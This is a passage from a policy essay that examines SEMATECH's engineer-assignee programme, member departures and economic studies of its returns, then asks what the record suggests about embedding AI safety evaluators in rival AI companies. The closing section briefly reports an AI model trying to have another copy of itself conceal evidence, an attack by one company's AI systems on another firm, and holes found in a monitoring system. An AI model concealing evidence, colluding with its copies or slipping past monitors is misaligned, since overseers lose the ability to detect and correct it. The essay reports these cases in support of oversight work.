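Micron, LSI Logic and Harris, which all left SEMATECH, are the obvious candidates for firms that absorbed too little. GAO listed Micron and LSI Logic as having withdrawn in 1992 but did not list Harris, which is consistent with other accounts that Harris left in 1993. Flamm and Wang date all three departures to 1992 and say only that the firms left for various reasons.

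All three had complained about the turn toward equipment companies, and Harris and LSI Logic gave GAO a similar reason for their disappointing returns. Neither said its engineers had been unable to use SEMATECH's results.

LSI Logic had used some of SEMATECH's results. One of its executives was among the seven who told GAO in 1991 that the results had helped their companies, and all seven were generally satisfied with SEMATECH's research priorities. The simplest way to reconcile the two reports is that LSI Logic got something useful from SEMATECH but decided that it wasn't worth the dues. It is also possible that the executive was being polite to the auditors, or that the company changed its mind over the following year.

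Other members liked the same change of direction. Craig Barrett, Intel's chief operating officer, told the Los Angeles Times in 1991 that SEMATECH had begun by "trying to be all things to all people" and was achieving more since narrowing its work. The National Academies suggested the change might have reflected the wishes of the largest members, who mainly wanted a reliable American supply of important equipment. SEMATECH's 1989 decision to cut back its own memory-chip production may have been a particular loss for Micron, which made memory chips.

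Still, the complaint about the agenda could reflect a problem of absorption. According to the National Academies, SEMATECH's officials turned to equipment partly because they assumed that the widely varying quality of members' factories would limit the spread of highly sophisticated process technology. But a better machine improves yield only if a firm can fit it into a good process, so members with weaker processes could also have had trouble with the new agenda. They might have said, sincerely, that SEMATECH was working on the wrong things.

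The three departing firms show little sign of this weakness. In 1991 Harris sold the Defense Department an estimated $240 million worth of integrated circuits, more than any other company. By 1995 Micron was the world's 15th-largest maker of integrated circuits, according to the ranking Ham and colleagues used. Neither figure measures how well a firm learns from outsiders, but these companies could probably understand a new etching machine.

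Micron also came back, but only to join SEMATECH's manufacturing initiative in 2007. The initiative worked on reducing the cost of each wafer and chip. A spokesperson told Semiconductor Digest (2007) that its goals were "better aligned for our business needs". This comment is consistent with a disagreement over the agenda, but it is weak evidence about decisions Micron made 15 years earlier.

Even a satisfied member could come close to leaving. Motorola had reported a good return in 1992 and was filling its new fab with American equipment. But in 1998, according to Tech Monitor, it gave two years' notice that it would withdraw unless SEMATECH's research moved closer to its own interests. It was then paying $20 million a year and had 20 people on site.

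Members that disliked the agenda also had a financial reason to leave, since they were paying between $1 million and $15 million a year in dues. The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned GAO that SEMATECH would have a "free-rider" problem if nonmembers could get much the same benefits without paying. A chipmaker that expected only better machines from SEMATECH could leave, save its dues and buy the machines a few months later. This was probably not yet very tempting, since the ten nonmembers that GAO interviewed had generally received slight benefits at most, but much of the new equipment was only just reaching the market.

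Disagreement over the agenda therefore explains the three departures better than weak absorption does, and cost made the disagreement matter more. The direct evidence that any particular member was unreceptive is very weak. LSI Logic and Harris reported poor returns but gave a reason other than weak absorption, and Micron did not answer. There is no published count of the SEMATECH results that each firm tried and failed to use. It is much better supported that members in general differed in their ability to use results, because their products, plants and building schedules plainly differed.

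### MCC, the other consortium in Austin

Researchers studied the transfer of results more closely at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), where, as at SEMATECH, member companies had to turn the results into something they could use or sell. MCC began work in Austin in 1983, four years before SEMATECH incorporated. By 1991 it had 22 shareholder companies, 36 associate members, 430 full-time employees and an annual budget of about $60 million, according to Sung and Gibson in *Knowledge and Technology Transfer*. It had won 56 patents and issued more than 50 licenses.

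MCC relied heavily on direct hires. The National Academies judged that the large share of outsiders on its staff appeared to have hindered technology transfer, and suggested that staff borrowed from member firms might be SEMATECH's most important asset for transferring technology. A researcher whom MCC hired from a university might understand a new program better than anyone else, but she had no former colleagues at a member firm to call and no job there to return to, so the firm would need one of its own employees to learn what she knew.

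MCC and SEMATECH differed in their time horizons as well as their staffing. MCC planned projects of 6 to 10 years in fields such as artificial intelligence, computer architecture and superconductivity. A company might change its products or lose interest before an 8-year project produced anything. SEMATECH mostly worked on machines that its members could use within a few years, so its results would probably have been easier to transfer even if it had hired everyone directly. MCC would probably have had trouble even with many assignees. The National Academies reported no comparison that would separate the effects of staffing and long-term research.

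Some of MCC's members worried that it was producing little they could sell, and MCC later put more emphasis on short-term projects and incremental improvements. Cohen and Levinthal had noted that joint ventures often face this kind of pressure. They thought it came partly from the cost of absorbing results, since members prefer work they can use without first building up much new expertise.

*R&D consortia and technology transfer* (Gibson, Smilor and Avery, 1989) was among the first studies of how MCC's results reached its members. It focused on the mode of transfer, who took the initiative and whether the process continued over time. It also found differences in values between MCC and the companies that owned it. Researchers often describe such differences as academic versus business values, or long-term versus short-term thinking. An assignee has the advantage of having worked on both sides.

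Smilor and Gibson later used interviews, records and a survey to identify four influences on technology transfer. Communication covers how well people convey what others need to know, and ranges from direct conversation to mailed reports. Distance can be physical or cultural. Motivation includes rewards and recognition for people who pass on or take up a technology. Equivocality is the room for interpretation that a technology leaves.

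Sung and Gibson describe a survey that yielded the same four influences. The questionnaire went to 430 people, including MCC's scientists and managers, assignees, and representatives of the member companies, and 146 (34 percent) replied. The questionnaire had 61 questions about what helped or hindered transfer, which Sung and Gibson combined into 16 items. Person-to-person contact had the highest average score, at 5.66. Setting up a transfer office scored 3.92, and collaborative research programs had the lowest score, at 2.38.

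Sung and Gibson then used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together. The four groups it produced correspond to the four influences but account for only about 34 percent of the variation in the 16 items, so other things clearly affected people's answers too. Person-to-person contact fitted rather loosely into the communication group, despite its high score. The four influences are still a sensible way to organize the subject.

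Respondents also fell into four clusters. One cluster of 38 people gave relatively favorable answers on all four influences, a second of 31 gave relatively unfavorable ones on all four, and the other two, with 77 people between them, were mixed. Sung and Gibson argue that transfer is most likely to succeed under the conditions the first cluster described and least likely under those the second described. This is reasonable, but the clusters sort people by their opinions, not by whether their companies adopted anything from MCC. Someone who had watched a project fail might remember the communication as poor because of the failure.

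The studies of MCC are not fully independent of one another, because David Gibson worked on all of them. He also wrote a 1994 book about the consortium with Everett Rogers. Sung and Gibson based their questionnaire on Gibson and Smilor's earlier case studies, so it isn't surprising that the same four influences emerged. None of this work can show whether Harris or LSI Logic was unreceptive to SEMATECH. The survey covered a different consortium with a different kind of staff and research, and Sung and Gibson did not break down its results by company.

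### How other consortia learned to use their results

Omidvar and colleagues criticize much of the research since Cohen and Levinthal for treating absorptive capacity as a fixed stock, measured by a firm's research spending or patents. In their own study of three research collaborations, they treat it as something that develops while partners work together. They describe three kinds of boundaries that knowledge has to cross: between organizations, between departments of the same organization, and between different kinds of work.

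An assignee crossed the boundary between organizations by moving to Austin. When she returned, she still had to reach the purchasing department and the firm's other plants, and explain an experiment to people who ran production lines. Omidvar and colleagues also assume that firms with experience of collaboration start with more absorptive capacity. SEMATECH's members had little such experience in 1988, so they may well have improved with practice. AT&T and Texas Instruments first broke even in 1991, which is consistent with such improvement but could also be simply because SEMATECH was finishing more projects by then.

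*Sustainable Collaboration* (Petrick, Echols and colleagues, 2006) examines the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, led by the controls company Honeywell, which tried to help refinery and chemical plant operators handle floods of computer alarms. After more than a decade, the consortium had produced new products and techniques, but the petrochemical industry had not widely adopted them.

Petrick and colleagues thought the consortium needed different people at different stages. Scientists with similar backgrounds were good at agreeing on goals and doing the early research. Testing required staff who operated plants, and adoption also required the support of managers. Many of the original representatives stayed for years. Their commitment kept the work going but also made the group less open to newcomers and new ideas. The consortium eventually began to involve more of the people who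 would use its products.

SEMATECH had less of this problem because its assignees usually left after two years, and many had worked in factories before they came. A member firm could also lend a researcher while SEMATECH was designing a machine, then send an engineer from the plant where the machine would go.

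## What the measured benefits show

GAO established through interviews that member firms used some of SEMATECH's results, but not how much those results were worth. Economists tried to measure that value in four main studies. Link, Teece and Finan estimated the return on a sample of projects. Irwin and Klenow compared research spending at member and nonmember firms, and Flamm and Wang later redid that comparison. John Horrigan looked at stock prices.

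### What members thought they got back

SEMATECH itself reported the most favorable figures. When it had been operating for nearly 20 years, its strategist Randy Goodall told an international conference that members were earning 540 percent a year on what they paid in, and that the consortium had been worth $2 billion to them over the previous five years. Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH’s collaborative model* reports both figures but doesn't explain how SEMATECH calculated them.

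The $2 billion and 540 percent figures are hard to reconcile. Two billion dollars over five years is $400 million a year, which is a 540 percent gain only if the members together paid about $63 million a year. According to Flamm and Wang, they paid about $100 million a year in the early 1990s and more after the federal subsidy ended. At $100 million a year, the gain would be 300 percent, which would still be excellent. The two figures may cover different periods, but outsiders had no way to check either one.

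Intel made a more modest claim. Irwin and Klenow cite a 1992 press report that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, while paying SEMATECH about $17 million a year. Over four years, those payments would total about $68 million, so the estimated savings were roughly three to four times what Intel paid. But Intel was also improving its factories on its own, so it would have had trouble telling how much of the savings came from SEMATECH.

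Link, Teece and Finan (1996) took a more systematic approach. They surveyed member companies about the value of a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993, and calculated the members' internal rate of return. This is the annual interest rate at which a project's discounted benefits equal its discounted costs. A project that cost $1 million and paid back $1.5 million a year later would have a rate of 50 percent. Flamm and Wang describe the study but don't report the rate.

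The main weakness is that members had never consistently tracked what SEMATECH was worth to them, so their answers were partly guesses. When a company declined to guess, Link and his colleagues counted the benefit as zero, and they warned that their rates were probably too low. But they studied only completed projects, which may have pushed the rates up by leaving out any that SEMATECH had abandoned.

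Members had no good figures, which is a little surprising because Benzmiller notes that SEMATECH adopted new formulas for return on investment in 1990. Link and Finan (1997), in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, explain that consortium managers and member companies thought evaluations of returns would lack rigor and take too much work. SEMATECH should have been easier to evaluate than most consortia because, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80 percent of its research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years.

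The return to taxpayers is even less clear. Gordon Moore told the National Research Council symposium that Intel was paying more in taxes every quarter than the government had ever spent on SEMATECH, but this comparison doesn't show that SEMATECH helped Intel. Benzmiller concluded that the government got no tangible return, because it could not steer the work toward its own research needs. This seems too harsh, since the National Security Agency and the Navy installed a stepper that SEMATECH had helped develop.

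### How spending less can be a benefit

Irwin and Klenow tested whether joining SEMATECH changed the share of sales that a firm spent on research. They used figures for 1970 to 1993, mainly from companies' published accounts, on 71 firms whose main business was classified as semiconductors. The sample included only six of the 14 SEMATECH members: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments.

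Four averages give a rough version of their comparison. The six members spent 10.5 percent of sales on research before 1988 and 11.4 percent afterwards. Nonmembers' share rose from 7.4 percent to 11.3 percent. If the members' share had risen by the same 3.9 points, it would have reached 14.4 percent, 3 points higher than it did.

The group of nonmembers changed as new companies entered the industry in the mid-1980s, and a young chip company may spend heavily on research before it has much to sell. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own usual level of spending. They removed effects common to all firms in a given year, such as a slump in sales, and adjusted for the firm's age and its research spending the year before. They attributed any remaining difference in a firm's SEMATECH years to its membership. By this method, they estimated that membership reduced a firm's research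 spending by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales.

The members in the sample had combined sales of $20.7 billion in 1991. A reduction of 1.4 percent of sales, roughly the middle of the range, comes to about $300 million a year.

The fall in members' spending could be a benefit. Two chipmakers that would each spend $10 million testing the same etching machine could instead share one test for $5 million each and learn just as much. Irwin and Klenow called this the "sharing" hypothesis. Under their alternative, "commitment", SEMATECH gets members to pay for research that no firm would do alone because its rivals would benefit too. Commitment would have raised members' spending by up to 1 percent of sales, so the fall fits sharing better.

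Flamm and Wang learned in a 2001 interview at SEMATECH that members' reported research spending included their consortium dues, so the members did not simply move research off their books. A firm's research spending also falls as a share of sales if its sales grow faster than its research budget. Irwin and Klenow got similar results when they measured research against assets, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

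A member could save 1.4 percent of sales even if only a small part of SEMATECH's work replaced its own research. In Irwin and Klenow's simplest model, 14 equal members each pay 1 percent of sales and the government matches it, so the common budget equals 28 percent of one member's sales. If a fraction *θ* of that budget replaces research a member would have done itself, the member can cut its own research by 28*θ* percent of sales. It still pays 1 percent in dues, so its total research spending falls by 28*θ* − 1 percent of sales. For that fall to reach 1.4 percent, *θ* needs to be only about 0.09, or 9 cents of every dollar SEMATECH spent.

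In these studies, *θ* is the closest thing to a measure of absorptive capacity. Irwin and Klenow let it differ between firms and suggested that the firms that left might have had low values. But they did not estimate it for any individual firm, and a low value could mean either that a firm couldn't use SEMATECH's results or that it didn't need them.

Of the 14 current and former members asked whether SEMATECH had changed their research spending, five replied. Three said it had made no difference, and two said it had let them spend less. These answers are consistent with some saving, but they come from just over a third of the members.

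Productivity would be better evidence that firms were using what they learned, since a plant with better methods should produce more per worker. Members' productivity growth rose from 9.6 percent a year to 13.1 percent after 1988, while nonmembers' growth fell from 9.2 percent to 8.9 percent. After adjustments like those for research spending, estimates of the effect of membership ranged from a gain of 5.8 percentage points to a slight loss, and none was precise enough to distinguish from zero.

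### A second look at the spending figures

Flamm and Wang obtained some of Irwin and Klenow's data and could not reproduce many of the published results. They found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped the results for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets. They also calculated that one estimated fall, published as 1.04 percent of sales, should have been 0.01 percent, which is practically no change.

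The sample also mixed very different businesses. Only 11 of the 71 firms made a broad range of chips, including all six SEMATECH members in the sample. Another 27 made a narrower range of chips, 10 designed chips but had no factories, and 11 made only simple parts such as single transistors. The other 12 did not make semiconductors. Flamm and Wang ran the comparison on more similar firms, then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998.

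The table gives their estimates of how membership changed research spending as a percentage of sales. One column weights every firm equally, and the other gives more weight to firms with more assets.

| Firms compared | Data to | Equal weight | More weight to larger firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 71 original firms | 1993 | −0.01 | −1.53 |
| Broad-range chipmakers | 1993 | −0.21 | −1.29 |
| All makers and designers of integrated circuits | 1993 | +0.07 | −1.21 |
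| Broad-range chipmakers | 1998 | +1.24 | −2.28 |
| All makers and designers of integrated circuits | 1998 | −6.53 | −3.70 |

All the estimates in the last column are negative, so larger members probably spent less than they otherwise would have. The equal-weight estimates vary too much to support any conclusion. The estimate of −6.53 has a standard error of about 8.5, so the data are compatible with a change ranging from a fall of 23 percent of sales to a rise of 10 percent.

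These are first-year effects. Firms change their research budgets gradually, so Flamm and Wang also calculated a long-run effect. If the first-year change is *s* and a fraction *r* of any change carries over to the next year, the total eventually reaches *s*/(1 − *r*). For the makers and designers of integrated circuits up to 1993, *s* was −1.21 and *r* was 0.36, which gives a long-run fall in research spending of about 1.9 percent of sales.

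The carry-over also causes a statistical problem. A model that includes both a firm's usual spending and its spending the year before gives biased estimates unless the data cover many years, and Irwin and Klenow had only six years in which any firm was a member. Flamm and Wang tried a method that uses year-to-year changes instead of levels and avoids this bias in large samples. Their estimates were much less precise, and they no longer found a significant effect on members' spending.

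They also argued that even a reliable estimate would not show what kind of research SEMATECH did, because sharing research can raise spending as well as lower it. Suppose two firms each need $30 million of preliminary research before they can start a $20 million project that would earn $40 million. Neither will go ahead alone, since it would spend $50 million to earn $40 million. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and both go ahead, so their total research spending rises from zero to $70 million.

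Flamm told the National Research Council symposium that SEMATECH's effect on members' spending was about zero. In the later paper, Flamm and Wang concluded that the consortium seemed to reduce spending somewhat, but they had little confidence in the model. They were certain only that many members valued SEMATECH, because those members kept paying after the subsidy ended. But Moore told the symposium that almost no new American companies had joined, even though the number of chip companies had grown rapidly.

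A comparison with nonmembers also misses any benefit that nonmembers shared. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, argued that SEMATECH helped speed up the whole industry by leading its "roadmap", a joint plan for the technology that future chips would need. The time between generations of manufacturing technology fell from three years to two. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 40 percent a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62 percent a year from 1995 to 1999. Irwin and Klenow's method would have subtracted any such gain along with everything else that affected all firms in a given year. Flamm acknowledged that stronger competition also quickened the pace. As a government official, he had helped devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms.

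### Computer makers and pure chipmakers

Horrigan's 1996 dissertation used event studies, which compare a company's stock price around an announcement with the price expected from the wider market's movements. If a stock normally rises 1 percent when the market rises 1 percent, but rises 3 percent on such a day when the company makes an announcement, the researcher attributes the extra 2 percent to the announcement.

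According to Flamm and Wang, Horrigan found that SEMATECH's technical announcements had a strong positive effect on members that both made chips and used them in their own systems, such as IBM, Digital Equipment, Rockwell, Hewlett-Packard and AT&T. The announcements had little effect on companies that mainly sold chips, such as Intel, Texas Instruments and Advanced Micro Devices. Some evidence suggested that nonmembers gained a little too.

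Competition among chipmakers explains this at least as well as the possibility that computer makers were better at absorbing SEMATECH's results. If a better machine cuts every chipmaker's cost by $1 a chip and competition then cuts the price by $1, the chipmakers keep none of the saving. A computer maker saves $1 on every chip it buys, even if its own engineers have learned nothing from SEMATECH. This would also explain why nonmembers gained.

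The firms' own reports don't fit the absorption reading well either. Advanced Micro Devices had reported to GAO a better overall return than AT&T had. Intel claimed large savings, yet its stock price hardly responded. Because stock prices respond only to news, this may mean that investors already expected those savings.

Stock prices also move when investors hear about a result, which may be years before a plant uses it. An engineer who later brought that result back to her firm and made it work would not affect Horrigan's estimate unless investors had anticipated her success. A better test of the two explanations would compare IBM's stock with the stocks of computer makers that bought all their chips. If those stocks rose as much, the gain would have come from using better chips, not from absorbing SEMATECH's research.

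### A test of the assignee program

None of these studies can separate the effect of assignees from that of SEMATECH's other activities. Every member sent assignees, but every member also received reports, attended workshops and could buy the improved machines. Irwin and Klenow's data record only whether a firm was a member in a given year, so a firm with two assignees counts the same as one with 38. Link and his colleagues valued projects regardless of how the results had reached the members.

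At the National Research Council symposium, the economist David Mowery listed what happened to returning assignees as a question for further research. He mentioned tentative evidence that SEMATECH's assignees and their firms had a different experience from those in Japan's earlier chip projects, but did not describe it.

A direct test of whether assignees helped their firms adopt results would track each result across member firms. For each project, a researcher would record which members had an assignee on it, when that person returned, and whether the firm was using the result two years later. The 14 members and the 54 projects under way in early 1991 would give 756 combinations of firm and project. The researcher could then test whether a firm was more likely to adopt results from projects its returned assignees had worked on than from other projects, after allowing for some results being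 easier to adopt. Comparing projects within each firm would avoid crediting assignees for adoption that happened because the firm was generally receptive.

Firms probably put assignees on the projects they cared about most, and might have adopted the results of those projects even without an assignee. A researcher could reduce this problem by looking only at projects that a firm had staffed, and comparing cases where the assignee returned to the firm with cases where she resigned, since the firms in both groups had cared enough to send someone. But a firm that loses its engineers may be badly run in other ways, so it would also help to compare plants within one firm. If the plant an assignee returned to adopted the result sooner than similar plants with the same machines, her presence would be a likely reason.

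Comparing firms on one project would not be enough. Suppose exactly eight of the 13 firms that answered GAO in 1992 had adopted the cost-of-ownership model, including six of the seven firms with an assignee who had returned from that project and two of the six without one. If returning assignees made no difference to adoption, a gap at least that large in their favor would still occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. The researcher would need to combine many projects, using SEMATECH's staffing records and the member firms' records of what each plant had installed.

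## What this suggests about placing AI safety staff in rival companies

By late 2026, embedded assessors from outside evaluation organizations were working inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and were about to start similar work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. At least in principle, they had access close to an employee's. Like SEMATECH's assignees, they worked for one organization at the offices of another. But their job was to check the host company, and they did not work for a competitor that could use what they learned.

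### The outsiders already inside

AI companies had used outside testers for years, but the testers usually worked remotely. In June 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which let it send requests to the model over the internet. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the write-up. METR (2026) said the review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information.

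That September, leaders of the AI companies called for slower development and promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive such access. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that analyzes what happens inside a model as it runs.

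The terms in the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the OpenAI documents quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor and host | People or time | Access | Publication |
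|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in preset categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two public reports; OpenAI can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavorable |
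| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about models it has not released |
| METR at OpenAI | A first phase covering one very large training run | Saved versions of the model from that run, and records of its training and misbehavior | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
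| Goodfire at OpenAI | A group of its researchers | The internals of models in training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, for a study it did there from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR can afford to refuse the money, since it reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

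OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

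OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, without exchanging staff. Each ran its own safety tests, through an API, on models the other had released, and then published the results. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that comparing notes helps because there are too many ways to design a test scenario for any single team to explore them all.

### Checking, borrowing and hiring

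An assessor's findings can be useful even if the host dislikes them, but readers may distrust them if the assessor works for a rival. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR could say so publicly because it doesn't compete with Anthropic. If an OpenAI employee had written the same thing, readers would have wondered whether she was trying to hurt a rival. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. An assignee from a competitor would probably hold equity in the competitor, which is also a conflict of interest because she could gain from findings that hurt the host.

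When a researcher changes employers, the new company gains her know-how and the old one doesn't get it back, so job changes give no company a reason to share anything. Assessors can also move to the companies they assess. One member of METR's team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

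An assignee would stay on her own company's payroll, learn beside people from other companies and go back to use what she learned. None of the arrangements in the table does this, and neither did the 2025 tests. Goodfire's project is the closest to SEMATECH's later work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In SEMATECH's terms, though, Goodfire is more like an equipment supplier than a member firm. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. Other AI companies could have lost a supplier if the sale had gone through, much as American chipmakers feared losing early access to the best Japanese machines.

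METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may already carry some tacit knowledge between them. Its staff can't repeat one company's secrets to the other, but they can learn which records to ask for and which reassuring answers to doubt.

SEMATECH's assignees also worked together at a separate site that belonged to none of their employers and could not sell chips. SEMATECH never placed Intel's engineers inside Motorola. Putting an OpenAI employee inside Anthropic would go much further than anything SEMATECH tried, and its record offers little support for doing so. A joint safety laboratory to which several AI companies lent staff would be a closer equivalent.

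### What rivals could share

SEMATECH's members could discuss a faulty machine without giving away their recipes, and some AI safety work can be divided in a similar way.

Tests are probably the easiest thing to share. If two companies each have a set of tests that catches 60 percent of a model's dangerous habits, and what one set misses is unrelated to what the other misses, a company that ran both would catch 84 percent. With five such sets it would catch 99 percent. Real tests overlap more than this, so the gain would be smaller. The gain also depends on the companies keeping their tests different, because if all five adopted one common set, they would each catch only 60 percent.

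Test questions can also lose their value if they leak into training data. Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A joint laboratory would therefore have to keep some questions from the people who train models, including those at its member companies.

Monitoring tools, which watch what AI agents do inside a company and flag bad behavior, are another good candidate. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI in 2026 and found vulnerabilities in its monitoring system. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected systems in use, though METR had not verified this. If another company's monitor has the same weakness, its engineers could fix it without learning how OpenAI trains its models. They would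 have to keep the details private until everyone had fixed it.

Incident reports resemble the "similar trade secrets" that SEMATECH's members discovered they were all protecting. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including some in which it tried to have another copy of the model conceal evidence. Other developers may well have seen similar incidents and kept quiet about them. A written report can convey much of what happened, but an engineer who took part in the investigation can also explain which early signs her team missed.

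Most of the commercial secrets are in training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not publish key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR's staff had at least seen this material, but an assignee from OpenAI would have worked for the kind of company Anthropic wanted to keep it from.

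Some of the most important safety work lies between these extremes. To find out whether training rewards a model for deceiving people, Apollo's team needs to see the training data and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. A company that learned to prevent such deception might be unable to explain its method without describing how it makes its models more capable. AT&T had the same difficulty with the chip process it lent SEMATECH. A joint laboratory that avoided training would be easier to set up, but it would miss some of the causes of the behavior it was testing for.

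### Sending people and getting them back

The home companies largely decided whom to send to Austin, and an AI company could likewise choose which safety staff to lend. A safety team of 40 could lend two good people fairly easily, but a team of eight would lose a quarter of its staff. Their absence would also hurt more if the company's models were improving quickly. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Managers in that position would have good reason to keep their best monitoring engineer and send someone they could spare.

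Secrecy would be harder to manage than at SEMATECH because a model, unlike a fab, can be stolen by copying its weights, the numbers that make it work, onto a storage device. The laboratory would also be a target for thieves. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public AI models, and that in May others probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through an endpoint it had accidentally exposed. METR believed the attackers got nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. An organization that held unreleased models from several companies would attract more determined attackers.

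The laboratory could avoid much of this danger by working on models that companies had already released. SEMATECH did something similar when it started with memory chips that two of its members already knew how to make. Safety researchers could then concentrate on whether a monitor worked. They would sometimes miss problems that only appear in newer models, so each company would still have to test the tools on its own unreleased models.

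Ownership of inventions looks simpler. Under SEMATECH's patent rule, an assignee's employer owned her inventions and every member could use them free, which would suit monitoring software reasonably well. Companies could also publish most of the results, because a safety tool can benefit the company that invented it even when a competitor uses it. If one company's model caused a disaster, the public and the government would probably turn against all of them. This shared risk weakens the free-rider problem that SEMATECH faced, but a company might still prefer to let the others pay.

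The return to the home company could be the weakest part of an AI scheme. Spencer's warning about returning assignees who weren't promoted applies here too, because a safety researcher who had just spent a year impressing people from other AI companies would be easy to recruit. She would also need to believe that her job would still exist when she returned. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face. A researcher considering a year away would probably notice these firings, whatever the reasons for them.

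Korbak's departure also matters because someone inside the company has to understand an outside finding, know which team can act on it and persuade that team to do so. When that person leaves, the finding may go unused even if nobody objects to it. The research on returning workers also found that ties at home were especially important in getting colleagues to adopt a suggestion. Before an assignee leaves, an AI company should therefore name the team that will use her work, and that team should have authority over the relevant tests or monitors. If the team can only send suggestions to the people who train models, even a skilled assignee may change very little.

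### What antitrust law allows

The law that reduced the legal risks of joining SEMATECH is still in force, and Congress has since extended it to joint production and some standard-setting. It requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against any harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. To avoid triple damages, companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement. A laboratory that built tests and monitors would fit this law fairly well.

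The law's protection excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or marketing that the research doesn't reasonably require. Sharing the dates of coming model releases would be risky for the same reason. If companies agreed to delay their next models, they would be limiting competition directly, even if they did it for safety, and they would need separate legal advice or help from Congress. Assignees could test a monitor together without discussing any of these subjects.

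In December 2024 the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which had been in place since 2000. AI companies could still ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan before they started, which would take time but might reassure their lawyers.

Rules about hiring need particular care because companies that agree not to hire one another's workers can face criminal charges, as the agencies warned in guidelines issued in January 2025. A narrow restriction that a genuine collaboration reasonably needs is more likely to be legal. SEMATECH's no-hire rule was fairly narrow, because it covered only people on loan and bound only the consortium.

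In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to approach one another's employees. It objected that the agreements were broader than any joint project required, and the companies settled. A pact among AI companies not to recruit one another's safety researchers would invite the same objection. A safer option would be for the laboratory alone to promise not to hire an assignee during her stay and for a few months afterwards. OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors already include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

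An assignee could still resign to join a competitor. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar people from working for competitors. To get her back, her company would have to offer her a job she wanted.

### Two years and a hundredfold

A two-year stay made sense when each generation of chip manufacturing lasted about three years. AI changes much faster. METR tracks its progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter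 for AI research are still improving quickly but becoming harder to measure.

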